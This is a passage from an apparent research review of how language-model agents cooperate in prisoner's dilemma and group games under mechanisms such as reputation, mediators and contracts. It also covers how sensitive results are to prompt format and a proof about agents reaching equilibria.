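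- Contract: players can agree in advance on payments that depend on their actions.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the groups achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models become more common.

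| Condition | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, extended | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Cooperation fell by almost half when partners changed, even though players could still see how a new partner had behaved. In the reputation games, the models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. The extended record did no better than the simple one, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

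Errors would probably make cooperation between changing partners harder still. An agent that defected by mistake would next meet a stranger who sees only the defection and defects in turn. That stranger would then enter its own next match with a defection on its record. In a repeated pair, the mistake would affect only those two agents.

Contracts should cope better with errors, because they make cooperation the best move regardless of earlier moves. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as Kundu and colleagues' version, defecting gains a player 1 point whatever the other does. If each player pays the other a fixed sum for every recorded defection, a sum above 1 point outweighs that gain. If 10% of moves are recorded as their opposite, a defector pays 90% of the time and a cooperator 10% of the time, so the payment has to exceed 1.25 points. Cooperators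 sometimes pay by mistake, but on average they receive as much as they pay, and nobody has a reason to retaliate. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, because CoopEval's games had no errors.

The 99% figure for repetition also comes from games without errors. In the Moran-process studies, aggressive strategies took over more often when errors could alter moves, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold with noise.

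### Groups of up to 256

Willis, Zhao and colleagues moved from pairs to groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 members. As in the earlier two-player study, models wrote the strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini wrote them from either a collective or a selfish point of view, and each model coded the strategies it had written. This produced 9,216 strategies for a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool resource game, each lasting 20 rounds. Each member learned only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so no strategy could single out a defector.

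The models differed considerably in how well their strategies performed when they played among themselves. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In larger groups, most users ended up selfish and earnings were low. In CoopEval, by contrast, selection increased cooperation under the mechanisms tested. Those mechanisms let players respond to a particular partner or sign a binding agreement, while players in the large anonymous groups could do neither.

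Large groups have trouble cooperating partly because of the payoffs. In the public goods game, each contribution takes 1 point from the contributor and gives the group 2 points to share equally. The contributor gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only 0.03 points in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is almost twice as large in the larger group.

The count of cooperators also becomes less useful as groups grow, because errors produce more accidental defections. Willis and colleagues added no errors, so their results do not show this. If errors flip 1% of moves, 256 players who all mean to cooperate complete only 8% of rounds without a defection. They have to ignore a few defections, and a deliberate defector can hide among them. If the members retaliate whenever they count four or more defections, they retaliate in 25% of rounds when everyone means to cooperate and in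 47% when one member always defects, so the rule only weakly deters the defector.

A larger group can also make errors less harmful if nobody reacts to them. In the study's common-pool game, a restrained player takes half of an equal share of the stock and a greedy one takes a full share. If 10% of restrained moves misfire in a very large group, the stock settles at about 86% of its maximum. In the earlier example with five fishers, a single misfire could cause the lake's fish stock to collapse, partly because their catches did not shrink with the stock.

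In the collective-risk game, a group needs spare contributors in case some contributions fail. At least half the group must contribute, or everyone loses a benefit worth 2 points. If exactly 32 of 64 players contribute and each contribution has a 1% chance of failing, the group reaches its target 72% of the time. With two more contributors, it does so more than 99% of the time. Each spare contributor gives up a point, so selfish players won't fill that role without some arrangement for taking turns.

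### How much one prompt can show

All these comparisons depend on the wording and layout of the prompts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested how much this matters in ten-round games with the standard payoffs. They described the same competitive character in a short paragraph, a bullet list or a table. Separately, they described the game in standard, moral or risk-related terms, and presented the game history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary totals. Two copies of a model played each other 30 times in each condition. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each change produced.

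| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Description of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Layout of the history | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

In the middle row, the results for all models except Gemini are statistically significant, while in the last row only GPT-5.2's is. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of its moves when the character description was a paragraph and in 23% when it was a bullet list.

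The two versions differ slightly in wording as well as format. The paragraph asks the model to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" a line of its own, so the change may partly reflect emphasis. Separately, if a program could not read a model's reply after one retry, it recorded a defection. This execution error can turn cooperation into defection but not the reverse, so a format that caused more unreadable replies would look less cooperative for a reason unrelated to strategy.

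The effect was often larger when models played each other. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programs and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The change was also larger against a copy for Claude, by 46 points, and for Gemini, by 29, but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek. A larger effect between copies makes sense because both receive the new format and each reacts to the other's defections. Of the four programs, only tit-for-tat reacts to the model, so the size of the gap depends partly on which programs Ye and colleagues chose.

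A single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model. The 75-point shift within GPT-5.2 is larger than the gap between the least and most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Reformatting a paragraph of the prompt as a list could change a ranking of models by leniency. Some findings hold up better across prompts. For example, four of Pal and colleagues' five models retaliated in every neutral version of the prompt. The evidence for GPT-4's forgiveness after a warning about mistakes, however, comes from one prompt.

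Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that the checks a simulation needs depend on how its results are used. Suggesting an idea requires only a few, such as trying another prompt and another model. Explaining why groups cooperate requires more, and advising on policy requires the most. By the same reasoning, studies of noisy games should probably vary both the error rate and the sentence that tells players about errors.

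### What players must see to reach an equilibrium

One way to avoid depending on particular prompts is to prove what agents with certain abilities will do. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents who learn about one another and plan ahead will eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if the game goes on indefinitely. The proof does not cover some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

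Each agent starts with beliefs about which strategies the others might be using and updates them after every round. It then draws one of these strategies at random, with probability proportional to how likely it now seems, and plays the best plan against it. Kang considers this a more realistic description of language models than perfect maximisation. If the agent initially gave some weight to what the others really do, its predictions along the actual course of play become accurate, and its plans become nearly the best available. When this is true of every agent, none can gain much by changing strategy.

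The equilibrium need not be cooperative. An agent that predicts only the next move and responds to it is guaranteed only to reach an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Kang's simulations with copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, fit this distinction.

The main proof assumes that everyone sees every action. It may still allow for execution errors, because a player who sometimes makes the wrong move by mistake looks like one who plays partly at random, and the agents' beliefs can include such players. Kang also extends the result to agents who have to learn their own payoffs from noisy private results, but that noise affects only what they observe about their own payoffs.

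False reports of moves are harder to handle. Suppose an agent correctly believes that its partner plays tit-for-tat, and the record then wrongly shows the partner defecting after the agent cooperated. If the agent assumes the record is always right, it permanently rules out tit-for-tat. If it assumes that 10% of entries are wrong, the false entry only cancels the evidence from one earlier cooperative round.

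Even that allowance does not help if the partner is the one who misread. The partner then defects in response to something that, as far as the agent knows, never happened. To predict such moves, the agent would need beliefs about what its partner saw as well as how its partner plays. Kang's agents don't need beliefs about what others saw, because their strategies all depend on the same history. If all agents read a single log, they again share a history, even if some entries are wrong.
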